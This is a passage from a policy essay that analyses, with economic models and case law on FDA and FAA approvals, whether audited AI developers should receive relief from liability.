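Under the directive, once a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the court can presume either or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it has to supply the evidence. The presumption in the May 2025 version of SB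 813 instead favored the developer.

An audit doesn't give the company immunity under the directive. A product can meet the mandatory safety rules and still be defective, though the company has a defense if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. The company also can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

If our hospital were in Paris, it couldn't claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim and property used exclusively for professional purposes isn't covered. It would have to rely on French contract or tort law for its scanners. But if the failed cooling had injured a patient, she could use the directive against the developer, and the company's clean audit wouldn't prevent her from winning.

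## When liability relief increases safety and when it reduces it

Lawsuits compensate people after an accident, and the prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to prevent one. Liability relief weakens that reason, but it can still make the public safer if the audit required to get it leads developers to take more care than the threat of a lawsuit would have.

The main theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that decide whether safety rules or lawsuits control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

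### How much care a developer pays for

Suppose a developer spends *x* a year on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, *p(x)*. If it would have to pay *L* after an accident, it chooses the *x* that minimizes its expected cost:

x + p(x) × L

Society wants to minimize x + p(x) × H, where *H* is the whole harm. The developer takes too little care when *L* is smaller than *H*. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, *L* can be smaller than *H* because a firm can't pay more than its assets, *A*, and because victims may not sue. If *q* is the chance that they sue, L = q × (the smaller of H and A).

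Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $10 billion in harm, and assume for now that it always has to pay (q = 1). In millions of dollars, A = 5,000 and H = 10,000. The yearly chance of an accident is p(x) = 0.02e^(−x/50), which is 2% with no spending on care and halves with every additional $34.7 million.

| Care ($ millions) | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost to society | Cost to developer |
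|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.34% | 134 | 154 | 87 |
| **34.7** | 1% | 100 | 134.7 | **84.7** |
| **69.3** | 0.5% | 50 | **119.3** | 94.3 |
| 104 | 0.25% | 25 | 129 | 116.5 |

Total cost is lowest when another dollar spent on care reduces expected loss by one dollar. For society, this point is 50 × ln 4 = 69.3. The developer loses at most $5 billion, so it stops at 50 × ln 2 = 34.7, which makes the accident twice as likely as it would be at society's optimum.

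This is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with few enough assets, $2.5 billion or less in this example, takes no care at all. Even the largest AI companies could be judgment-proof. Dean Ball, whose plan would give AI companies immunity in exchange for audits, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion in damage (quoted in Baker, 2026, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*). Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the company could pay for at most 16% of the damage.

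The problem is smaller under negligence law than under strict liability, because a careful firm owes nothing. If courts always accepted $69.3 million of care as enough, the developer would take that care without special relief, because carelessness would cost it $84.7 million.

### When the exchange works

Suppose the law gives full liability relief to a developer whose auditor confirms that it spent $69.3 million on care. The developer's cost falls from $84.7 million to $69.3 million, so it accepts the offer, and expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million.

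The developer keeps the whole financial gain. Without relief, victims lose $100 million on average and recover $50 million. With relief, they lose $50 million and recover nothing, so their uncompensated loss is $50 million either way. They are still better off with relief if the harm includes deaths, since money can't compensate the people who die.

If the auditor only has to confirm $20 million of care, the developer has even more reason to accept, because its cost falls by $64.7 million instead of $15.3 million. But expected harm rises to $134 million. In this example, relief makes the public safer only if the audited standard is between $34.7 million and $84.7 million. The developer would accept a standard below that range and take less care than before, and it would refuse one above it. It also has a strong reason to lobby for a lax standard or look for a lenient auditor.

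Low standards can also backfire through their effect on other companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its model for a particular market. Each chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. One co-author explains in Fast Company Middle East that a rule aimed at one company can change what the other does. A legislature that gave relief only to the developer would have to check that the company using the model didn't cut its own safety work in response.

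The right standard also depends on how often developers expect to lose in court. The next table varies the chance that the developer has to pay after an accident.

| Chance of paying | Care without relief ($ millions) | Expected harm without relief | Highest standard it would accept for full relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34.7 | 100 | 84.7 |
| 75% | 20.3 | 133 | 70.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 200 | 50 |
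| 25% | 0 | 200 | 25 |

Relief can secure the ideal $69.3 million of care only if the developer expects to pay in about three cases out of four. Plaintiffs in AI cases will often struggle to prove causation, so the actual chance may well be lower. But when lawsuits are weak, relief also sacrifices little care. At a 50% chance of paying, the developer would otherwise take no care, so even the $20 million standard reduces expected harm from $200 million to $134 million. Whether a given standard increases or reduces safety therefore depends on how much care the threat of lawsuits produced before relief.

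#### Smaller rewards, and penalties instead

This developer doesn't need full relief to accept the $69.3 million standard. If it always has to pay after an accident, it would accept the standard while keeping up to 61% of its liability, because its total cost would still be below $84.7 million. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, finds a different reason for partial liability. In his model, developers can give selected users early access while keeping attackers out, and partial liability can be best when it is too costly to make everyone else wait.

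A government could also require the audit and leave liability unchanged. The developer would then spend $69.3 million on care and expect to pay victims $25 million, for a total of $94.3 million. This is $9.7 million more than its total without an audit, so a $10 million yearly penalty for refusing would make it comply. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million per day would reach $10 million in ten days. The public would get the same reduction in risk as under full relief, and victims could still sue.

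*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a similar penalty to a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A catastrophe would hurt both competitors, whichever of them caused it, so its cost cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first. Liability after an extinction would be useless because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Each competitor would instead post capital in advance and forfeit it if it deployed an AGI without independent certification. The AGI would have to be worth at least *V\** before a competitor deployed it first:

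V\* = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [π(1 − 2S)]

Here *I* is the investment, *π* the chance that the AGI is safe, *S* the share of its value that goes to the follower, and *D* the posted capital. If *I* is $10 billion, *π* is 90% and *S* is 20%, *V\** is $18.5 billion without the penalty and $27.8 billion with $50 billion of posted capital. The formula counts the lost capital only when the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but the developer is supposed to forfeit it after any uncertified deployment, so the true deterrent would probably be stronger.

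### Care that an auditor can't see

We have assumed so far that the auditor can observe all the care that matters. But a safe developer also does things that no checklist captures well, such as giving engineers time to follow up on odd behavior or delaying a release because an experienced tester feels uneasy.

Suppose this unobserved care costs $10 million a year, and skipping it makes an accident three times as likely. Without relief, the developer pays for it, because its total cost is $94.7 million with the unobserved care and at least $139.6 million without it. With full relief for $69.3 million of audited care, the developer has no financial reason to spend the extra $10 million. It passes the audit and skips the unobserved care, and expected harm rises from $100 million to $150 million, even though the standard was right and the auditor was honest.

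Whether relief improves safety depends on how much the unobserved care reduces risk. If skipping that care only doubled the risk, expected harm would stay at $100 million, because the audited care halves the risk. If skipping it increased the risk by less than that, relief would still improve safety.

Partial relief could get the developer to take both kinds of care. If it keeps half its liability, accepting the deal and taking the unobserved care costs it $91.8 million, less than the $94.7 million it pays without relief. Skipping the unobserved care would save it $10 million but add $25 million to its expected payments to victims. It therefore takes both kinds of care, and expected harm falls to $50 million. In this example, the developer has to keep between 20% and 61% of its liability for the deal to have this effect. A legislature wouldn't know these numbers, but it could choose a limited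 presumption of care over immunity, so that the developer keeps enough liability to have a reason to take unobserved care.

Courts can sometimes examine aspects of a developer's care that auditors miss, because they only have to investigate after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that this makes detailed scrutiny cheaper. If the yearly chance of an accident is 0.5%, a $20 million investigation after each accident costs an average of $100,000 a year, compared with $5 million a year for an annual audit at that price. The investigators would also know which failure to look for. But they would arrive after the harm, so the saving justifies the delay only if developers expect the scrutiny and take care beforehand.

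Developers can also influence what investigators find, because they design part of the record of what happened. In Chan (2026), *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, the best liability rule for medical AI depends on that record and can range from no liability to strict liability, including a safe harbor. Relief based on logs could therefore reward developers for keeping logs that look good, unless the rules specify what developers must record.

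### Using rules and lawsuits together

A legislature that thinks audits are useful can require them without weakening liability. In his 1983 paper, Shavell compared safety regulation with liability and found that a combination usually works best.

The regulator in that model doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets the same standard for all of them. Without liability, that standard fits a firm with average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. Liability corrects some of this because firms know their own risks, and the more dangerous ones expect to pay more in damages.

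In Shavell's numerical example, potential harm is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000 per firm. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care. If firms also face a 90% chance of suit and have $80,000 in assets, the best standard falls to $70. That standard raises care only at firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability leads the rest to take more care than it requires.

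Shavell's figures imply that a firm spending $x on care has an accident chance of e^(−x/10). On that formula, if the legislature gave full relief to every firm that met the $70 standard, the most dangerous firm would cut its care from about $89 to $70, and an accident would become more than six times as likely. A standard that regulators set low because they expect lawsuits to induce further care is a bad condition for relief from lawsuits. Many safety standards are minimums of this kind, and as Shavell notes, meeting them generally doesn't protect a firm from liability.

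But if firms' assets fall to $60,000 and their chance of being sued falls to 50%, liability no longer makes any firm take more care than the best standard requires. Removing liability would not reduce safety, at least in a model where the regulator can check every precaution that matters.

A later paper, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, finds that combining the two can be best when money can't fully compensate victims, for example after a death. On AI in particular, an early version of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that mandatory testing wasn't enough by itself. If tests were cheap, testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers couldn't pay for all the harm. The May 2026 version relies more on official permission. There, the regulator achieves the best outcome by choosing between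 immediate release and a controlled trial, then using the trial's results to release or withdraw the system. Neither version treats passing a test as a reason to excuse the developer from paying for harm.

### The case for relief

Supporters of relief argue that lawsuits are a weak safeguard. If courts rarely make developers pay, or could collect only a small part of a catastrophic loss, protecting developers from lawsuits gives up little safety. In return, auditors see the developer's work before anyone is hurt, and if Fathom is right, their standards keep up with the technology better than the law does.

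Ball objects that developers don't know in advance what courts will count as reasonable care. Relief could also reduce this uncertainty. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that such uncertainty leads firms to take the wrong amount of care, and that safety standards can correct this. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, called the result a conjecture and completed the argument.

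The example shows how uncertainty can reduce care. If a developer thinks a jury will call it negligent whatever it does, negligence law works like strict liability, and the developer spends only $34.7 million. A credible promise that $69.3 million is enough would double its spending. But the doubt has to be severe for the promise to matter, because the developer would spend $69.3 million anyway if it thought a careful company had less than a 61% chance of losing. Kolstad and colleagues' remedy also keeps liability alongside the standard, and sets the standard lower than if it were used alone. Their paper supports clear standards much more than it supports relief for meeting them.

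A third argument for liability relief is that full liability can stop developers from releasing useful models. A developer earns only part of the value its model creates, but under full liability it pays for all the harm. Suppose a model is worth $150 million a year to society, and the developer earns $80 million of that. With proper care, the model's full cost to society is $119.3 million, so releasing it is worthwhile. The developer would withhold the model if it had to pay that full cost. With relief, it would pay $69.3 million and release the model.

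Relief can also lead to the release of models that do more harm than good. If a different model is worth $75 million in total and the developer earns all of it, the same deal leads the developer to release it, and society loses $44.3 million. Without relief, the model would have cost the developer $84.7 million, so the developer wouldn't have released it. A certificate that covers only how carefully a developer works can't distinguish these two models, so the auditor would also have to consider whether the benefits justify release.

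Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating their own models, because a written warning can become evidence against them. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan treats these perverse incentives as a separate problem for AI tort law. Relief for developers that look for problems could help without taking away victims' claims. Brundage and colleagues describe safe harbors that can give a smaller penalty or immunity to a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. A safe harbor that covered only government penalties would reward honesty and leave injured people free to sue.

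Ball's plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* is narrower than full immunity, because it covers only tort claims over users' misuse and leaves statutory duties in place. The paper also suggests weaker versions, such as protection only for incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or a rebuttable presumption that would cover all tort claims. These versions would leave developers more reason to take precautions that auditors can't see.

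### The case against relief

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to strengthen liability instead. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with scholars who see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrives. His main argument is that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers creating risks for other people without paying for them.

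This argument is strongest for new technology. A regulator can only write standards for dangers it knows about, but a developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for unknown ones. Liability relief removes that reason where official standards are least reliable. It could also weaken the checks that insurers provide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the California report, warns that if safe harbors or other gaps shield companies from liability, insurance no longer reflects risk accurately, even if a state makes it compulsory.

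According to the Harvard College (2026) announcement of his February talk, Weil proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

**Strict liability** would make developers pay for harm even if the victims couldn't identify a precaution the developers had missed. In Noema, Weil compares frontier AI with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which people are already liable however careful they were. Strict liability gives developers a reason to take care even where neither an auditor nor a court can observe it. But it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a company that would be bankrupted by a disaster has nothing more to lose if the disaster is bigger.

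**Compulsory insurance** could solve that problem if insurers could see how careful the developer was. In the example, a policy for the full $10 billion would cost $200 million a year with no care and $50 million with proper care, so the developer would spend $69.3 million on care. If the insurer couldn't tell the difference, it would charge the same premium either way, so the fully insured developer would take no care and expected harm would rise from $100 million to $200 million. Like auditors, insurers would struggle to judge care that leaves no record, though they would lose their own money if they judged it badly.

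A simpler rule would require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this can exclude poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile. Another remedy is to make parent companies or shareholders pay, which works best when they have money and can control the developer. Rich companies may also expect the state to rescue them, and a developer that did would worry less about losing everything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail and whether its companies are judgment-proof.

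In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that courts use punitive damages to charge developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Suppose that, at every level of care, a near miss is four times as likely as the $10 billion disaster, and that the disaster's victims could not collect $5 billion of their losses. If the developer paid $1.25 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, its expected payment would be 4 × p(x) × $1.25 billion = p(x) × $5 billion, which equals the expected losses that victims could not collect. The developer would then choose $69.3 million of care without any audit. Chen et al. support part of this idea with a model of AI products in which making developers pay more than the actual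 harm for ordinary losses can reduce excessive autonomy. But they also find that regulation can control extreme risks better than liability.

American courts might not allow such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $10 million in damage, Weil's charge would be 125 times the compensation.

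The plan also depends on near misses resembling the disaster. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would base damages on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk, which courts would find very hard to estimate. He also concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works badly if a disaster comes without warning, or if one laboratory's progress pushes its rivals to hurry. It wouldn't be fair or practical to make the first laboratory pay for what its rivals did.

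*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that making the supplier of a model liable increases spending on safety directly but reduces it indirectly, because everyone in the market earns less and has less to spend. In one case, the supplier passes the cost on to its customers through higher fees, so safety doesn't change. Liability relief could leave developers with more money, but they would still need a reason to spend it on safety.

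Ball's $500 million version of relief would protect certified developers after smaller incidents, the same cases in which Weil wants courts to award extra damages against them. Weil's approach makes more sense for catastrophic risk if small incidents give good warning of large ones. But if they mostly come from customer misuse unrelated to large incidents, punishing developers for them would discourage useful models without preventing many disasters.

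### What could be measured

Economic models can't settle how much care liability produces in practice, but evidence from existing safe harbors could help. *A Regulatory Compliance Defense for Data Breach Actions*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains that following a statute or industry custom doesn't usually provide a complete defense. Ohio's data-breach law does offer one, which makes it an unusual test. Researchers could compare breaches at Ohio businesses with those at similar businesses elsewhere, before and after the law took effect in 2018. They would also have to check how many businesses improved their security because of the law, and how many already met the standard and only gained a defense.

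In the Gujarat experiment, which addressed a related question, more accurate audits changed behavior mainly where a bad reading was likely to bring a severe penalty. A safe harbor creates such a penalty only if the developer would lose its protection after a bad audit and has reason to fear the lawsuits that follow.

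## Lawsuits after official approval of medicines, medical devices and aircraft

American courts have been deciding for decades how much an official approval should protect a manufacturer whose product later injures someone. Companies generally need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell medicines and medical devices, and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before they can sell aircraft. These requirements are stricter than those American law places on AI developers. Even so, several of the approvals leave the manufacturer open to lawsuits.

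### What each approval requires

A company with a new medicine usually tests it on people in three phases. The first involves about 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. The second involves up to several hundred patients. The third runs for one to four years with 300 to 3,000 patients, often comparing the medicine with a placebo. By the FDA's estimates, about 70% of medicines get past the first phase, 33% past the second and 25 to 30% past the third, so 6 or 7% of those that start get through all three. The FDA then aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review. It charged about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data in fiscal year 2025, and it approved 50 novel medicines in 2024.

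The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, mostly just register. Most Class II devices go through the *510(k)* route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The riskiest devices, in Class III, generally need *premarket approval* (PMA), for which the maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

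The FDA reviews PMA applications much more thoroughly than 510(k) submissions. It spent an average of 1,200 hours on each PMA application, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, and 20 hours on each 510(k), according to the Supreme Court. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) cites an industry survey in which companies spent an average of $75 million on a PMA and $24 million on a 510(k). The FDA's fees in 2025 were only about $541,000 and $24,000, so nearly all the expense is in testing and waiting. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route and approves a few dozen original PMAs.

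The FAA issues a *type certificate* for an aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that it meets published safety standards. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an existing type takes three to five. It leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers, as it did with the 737 MAX.

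### What approval is worth in court

The Supreme Court first ruled on lawsuits over medical devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, which she blamed on a defective wire. The FDA had reviewed the pacemaker through its 510(k) process, checking only that it resembled older pacemakers. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* explains that this process imposes no federal requirements specific to the device, so state law had nothing to conflict with and Lohr could sue.

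In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result and barred a patient's claims over an approved device. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had premarket approval, and the federal statute forbids a state to "establish or continue in effect" any requirement that differs from the federal ones or adds to them. The Court reasoned that a jury that finds a design careless is in effect requiring a different design. It also thought a jury would see the injured patient but not the patients the device had helped.

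The vote was 8 to 1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling bars claims for strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labeling if they would impose requirements beyond the federal ones. A patient can still sue if the company broke the federal requirements, for example by making the device differently from the approved design. But she can't sue the company for deceiving the FDA to get its approval, because the Court had ruled out such claims in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001).

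A year after *Riegel*, the Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea medicine, in a way that let it reach an artery. A Vermont jury found that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. The FDA had approved the label, but the Court upheld the verdict 6 to 3. Congress had not written a clause for medicines like the one for devices, and FDA rules let the company strengthen its warning without waiting for permission. To escape liability, the company would have needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

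By contrast, the Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients can't sue makers of generic medicines for failing to warn, because those makers must copy the brand-name label. Two patients with the same injury from the same drug may therefore have different rights, depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or generic version.

A type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, gives aircraft makers little protection from lawsuits. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna crashed shortly after takeoff, and his widow blamed the design of the engine's carburetor. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the certificate shows that a design meets minimum standards and doesn't displace state law on defective designs. Two years later, the same court rejected the engine maker's argument that federal rules had prevented it from using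 a safer design. The company had changed its designs before, and nothing showed that the FAA would have refused another change.

| Product | Review before sale | Can the maker make it safer without asking first? | Can victims sue over the approved design or warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMA device | About 1,200 hours, usually with trials | Rarely, apart from some stronger warnings | Mostly no |
| 510(k) device | About 20 hours | Yes, for small changes | Yes |
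| Brand-name medicine | Three phases of trials | Yes, for stronger warnings | Usually yes over warnings; courts disagree over designs |
| Generic medicine | Proof that it matches the brand | No | Mostly no |
| Aircraft | Five to nine years for a new type | Only for minor changes | Yes, under *Sikkelee* |

Makers of medical devices get more protection from lawsuits when the review is deeper, but this pattern does not hold elsewhere. New medicines go through some of the most demanding tests of any product, yet their makers still face lawsuits. Makers of generic medicines face a much lighter review and are hard to sue.

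Two other factors explain more: whether Congress wrote a preemption clause, as it did for medical devices, and whether federal law let the company make its product safer. Courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for not making a change that federal law forbade.

Congress has also given makers of small aircraft liability relief that does not depend on the quality of the review. Since 1994, the General Aviation Revitalization Act has barred most suits over airplanes and parts more than 18 years old. By that age, a serious design flaw has probably become apparent. A similar cutoff would be hard to apply to AI models, which rarely stay in use for more than a few years.

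### Michigan's shield for drug makers

In 1995, Michigan gave makers of FDA-approved drugs the protection from lawsuits that the Supreme Court later refused them in *Wyeth*. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), a maker or seller was immune from product liability if the FDA had approved the drug, and if the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the company's control. No other state gave drug makers a blanket defense. Supporters of the law argued that lawsuits discouraged research, held back safer drugs and raised insurance premiums.

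The immunity did not apply if the company had bribed an FDA official, or had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to deny or withdraw approval. But after *Buckman*, a federal appeals court held in 2004 that patients could use these exceptions only if the federal government itself had found fraud or bribery. Another appeals court disagreed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split 4 to 4 without settling the question.

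Michigan's liability shield blocked claims by governments as well as patients. Courts dismissed the claims of Michigan men who said that the antipsychotic Risperdal had made them grow breasts, while men in other states who said the same shared in a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars. The state's attorney general sued Merck for $20 million that Medicaid had spent on the painkiller Vioxx, alleging that the company had misrepresented the drug's safety. The courts treated this as a product liability claim and barred it. In 2020, judges also dismissed opioid claims by a later attorney general and by Monroe County.

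Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal on December 7, 2023, and it took effect the following February (Michigan Governor's Office, *Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable*, 2023). Defenders of the shield had suggested replacing it with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug was safe. The resulting law is close to that proposal, because the repeal kept an existing presumption that the maker isn't liable, along with caps on damages for pain and suffering (Faegre Drinker, *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*).

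Michigan's law is the most direct American trial of liability relief in exchange for approval, but it was a poor test of how relief affects safety. Drug makers sell the same pills in every state, and Michigan has about 3% of the country's population. If a hidden side effect would have cost a company $1 billion in damages nationwide, the law would have saved it about $30 million, leaving 97% of its financial incentive to be careful. Comparing injuries in Michigan and Ohio wouldn't reveal much either, since patients in both states took the same drugs.

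The promised research is just as hard to trace. A company didn't have to do any work in Michigan to benefit from the shield. In 2007 Pfizer announced that it would close its Ann Arbor laboratories, which employed about 2,100 people. The shield didn't prevent the closure, though it may have delayed it.

A state that offered AI developers immunity would face the same problem. A developer that sells one model across the country would remain liable in most places, so it would probably not cut its safety work much. The state's residents would give up compensation, and they would get little in return unless the developer had to do something extra to earn the immunity.

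### Device safety after *Riegel*

*Riegel* offers a better test than Michigan because it changed the law for the whole country on one day, and only for PMA devices. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after the ruling relative to those in low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with some liability having shifted to them from manufacturers. This shows that companies respond to immunity, but not whether the additional devices were good for patients, because a manufacturer with less to fear from lawsuits might release more useful devices, more dangerous ones, or both.

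*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks large lawsuits in which many patients sued over the same kind of device, covering 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After *Riegel*, a company's yearly chance of facing such a lawsuit over a given type of PMA device fell by about three percentage points relative to the chance for high-risk 510(k) devices.

The paper also found that while a case was active, the company was roughly 40% less likely to apply to the FDA with a new device of the type being litigated. Cases lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered within about two years of the end of the case, and the company's other products didn't suffer.

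The devices that companies did introduce during litigation looked safer. The share of their later incident reports that involved an injury or death was 21 percentage points lower than for earlier devices. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their patents to safety. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, and they warn that doctors may have avoided using the newer ones on their sickest patients.

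Together, these findings suggest that *Riegel* made devices somewhat less safe, since it reduced lawsuits and lawsuits seem to make devices safer. But this is an inference, as neither study measured whether PMA devices injured more people after 2008 than they would have without the ruling.

Rogers comes closer to comparing official review with liability directly. He studied devices that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I, which removed most of the review and, he argues, the legal protection that came with it. Reports of harm fell, most of all among larger companies, which are more likely to be able to pay damages. When the FDA later deregulated other Class II devices that already had no protection from lawsuits, safety barely changed, as one would expect if the threat of lawsuits, rather than the lighter review, had caused the earlier improvement.

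There are two reasons for caution. Rogers treats Class II devices as generally protected during the 1990s, but *Lohr* had opened the way to suits over 510(k) devices in 1996, so the difference in liability may have been smaller than he assumes. The devices were also well understood and fairly low-risk, whereas frontier AI is much more like a new kind of implant than like ventilator tubing. When the FDA moved riskier devices from Class III to Class II, some kinds of harm may have increased, though not by enough to rule out chance.

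Lawsuits also depend on what the public can find out. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file many of their incident reports, 5.8 million in all, in a database that it didn't publish. Galasso and Luo found that published reports made litigation more likely but unpublished ones did not. AI incident reports that only officials can read would probably do just as little to help injured people sue.

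In *Medical Device Dangers*, Horvath attributes as many as 83,000 deaths and 1.7 million injuries in a recent decade to medical devices, and argues that lawsuits push manufacturers to produce and disclose information about risk.

There is also evidence about suppliers that favors relief. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in the early 1990s, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for them. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, an earlier study by Galasso and Luo, found that the rise in suppliers' liability risk sharply reduced innovation in implants. Suppliers earned too little from implants to justify the risk of being sued, so some large suppliers left the market. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such suits and left the implant makers liable.

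A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model is in a partly similar position to DuPont's, because it may earn a few thousand dollars from a customer whose product could do millions in damage. But DuPont supplied an ordinary material and didn't design the implants, whereas an AI developer shapes how its model behaves and can often do more than the customer to prevent harm. The case for relieving the developer of liability is therefore weaker.

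### An "FDA for AI"

Two research groups have studied whether the FDA's methods would work for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) looks at Class III devices and concludes that foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, may pose risks at least as great. It recommends an approval process, including outside audits, before developers put such a model on the market. For high-risk uses, regulators would also approve the finished application.

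The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) looks mainly at medicines and takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It argues that FDA-style review fits finished applications best, since a reviewer can test whether, for example, software that reads X-rays works. Because nobody can list in advance every harm a general model might do, it suggests that the rules protecting banks from system-wide crises may be a better guide for those models.

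Both groups want stronger powers before release, when a company has the most reason to cooperate. Two of the Ada Lovelace paper's researchers stressed in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* that under an approval system, the developer has to prove its product is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would instead have to gather the evidence for an emergency order while the model stayed in use.

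The AI Now Institute also points out that the FDA requires proof that a medicine works, while AI policy concentrates on harm. Requiring similar proof for AI models would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which calls for a judgment on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk but doesn't require the developer to demonstrate those benefits.

The two groups differ on industry funding of regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory industry fees to help fund them. As an indication of the scale required, it cites Britain's aviation regulator, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. The AI Now Institute warns that companies that pay fees to the FDA have leverage over it because it must regularly submit its budgets to them. Both could be right, since a legislature could charge developers a fixed levy and give them no say in how the regulator spends it.

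#### A product that keeps changing

After a medical device receives premarket approval, its manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to make changes that affect its safety or effectiveness, according to Quimbee's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. AI models may change too often for a rule like that.

Medical devices also change after approval, so the contrast with AI models is smaller than it looks. Between 1979 and 2012, the FDA approved 77 original applications for pacemakers and similar heart implants, and more than 5,800 supplements to them. Since 2022, it has also had statutory power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes what it expects to change and how it will test each change, and can then make those changes without applying again. Regulators could use such plans for routine updates to AI models, but the plans would be less useful for new abilities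 the developer did not expect.

#### A product without a defined use

The FDA approves a medicine for a particular disease, dose and group of patients. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but they are trained, they can be sued for malpractice, and they see the patient again. Insurers can refuse to pay for a drug they think is useless. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a second line of defense when official review is too weak, and finds little like it in AI. Millions of people use a general-purpose model directly, for purposes its developer never tested.

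A license for frontier models could be limited to catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A reviewer can test for a short list of dangers even if the model has too many uses to check. But approval would then not cover most of the ways a model might hurt someone, so a court should treat it as irrelevant to a claim about, say, bad medical advice.

#### Tests that nobody has agreed on

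In a drug trial, researchers decide in advance what to measure, choose at random which patients get the drug, and compare their results with those of patients who didn't get it. AI evaluators have no equivalent method for showing that a model's safeguards will hold against a determined attacker.

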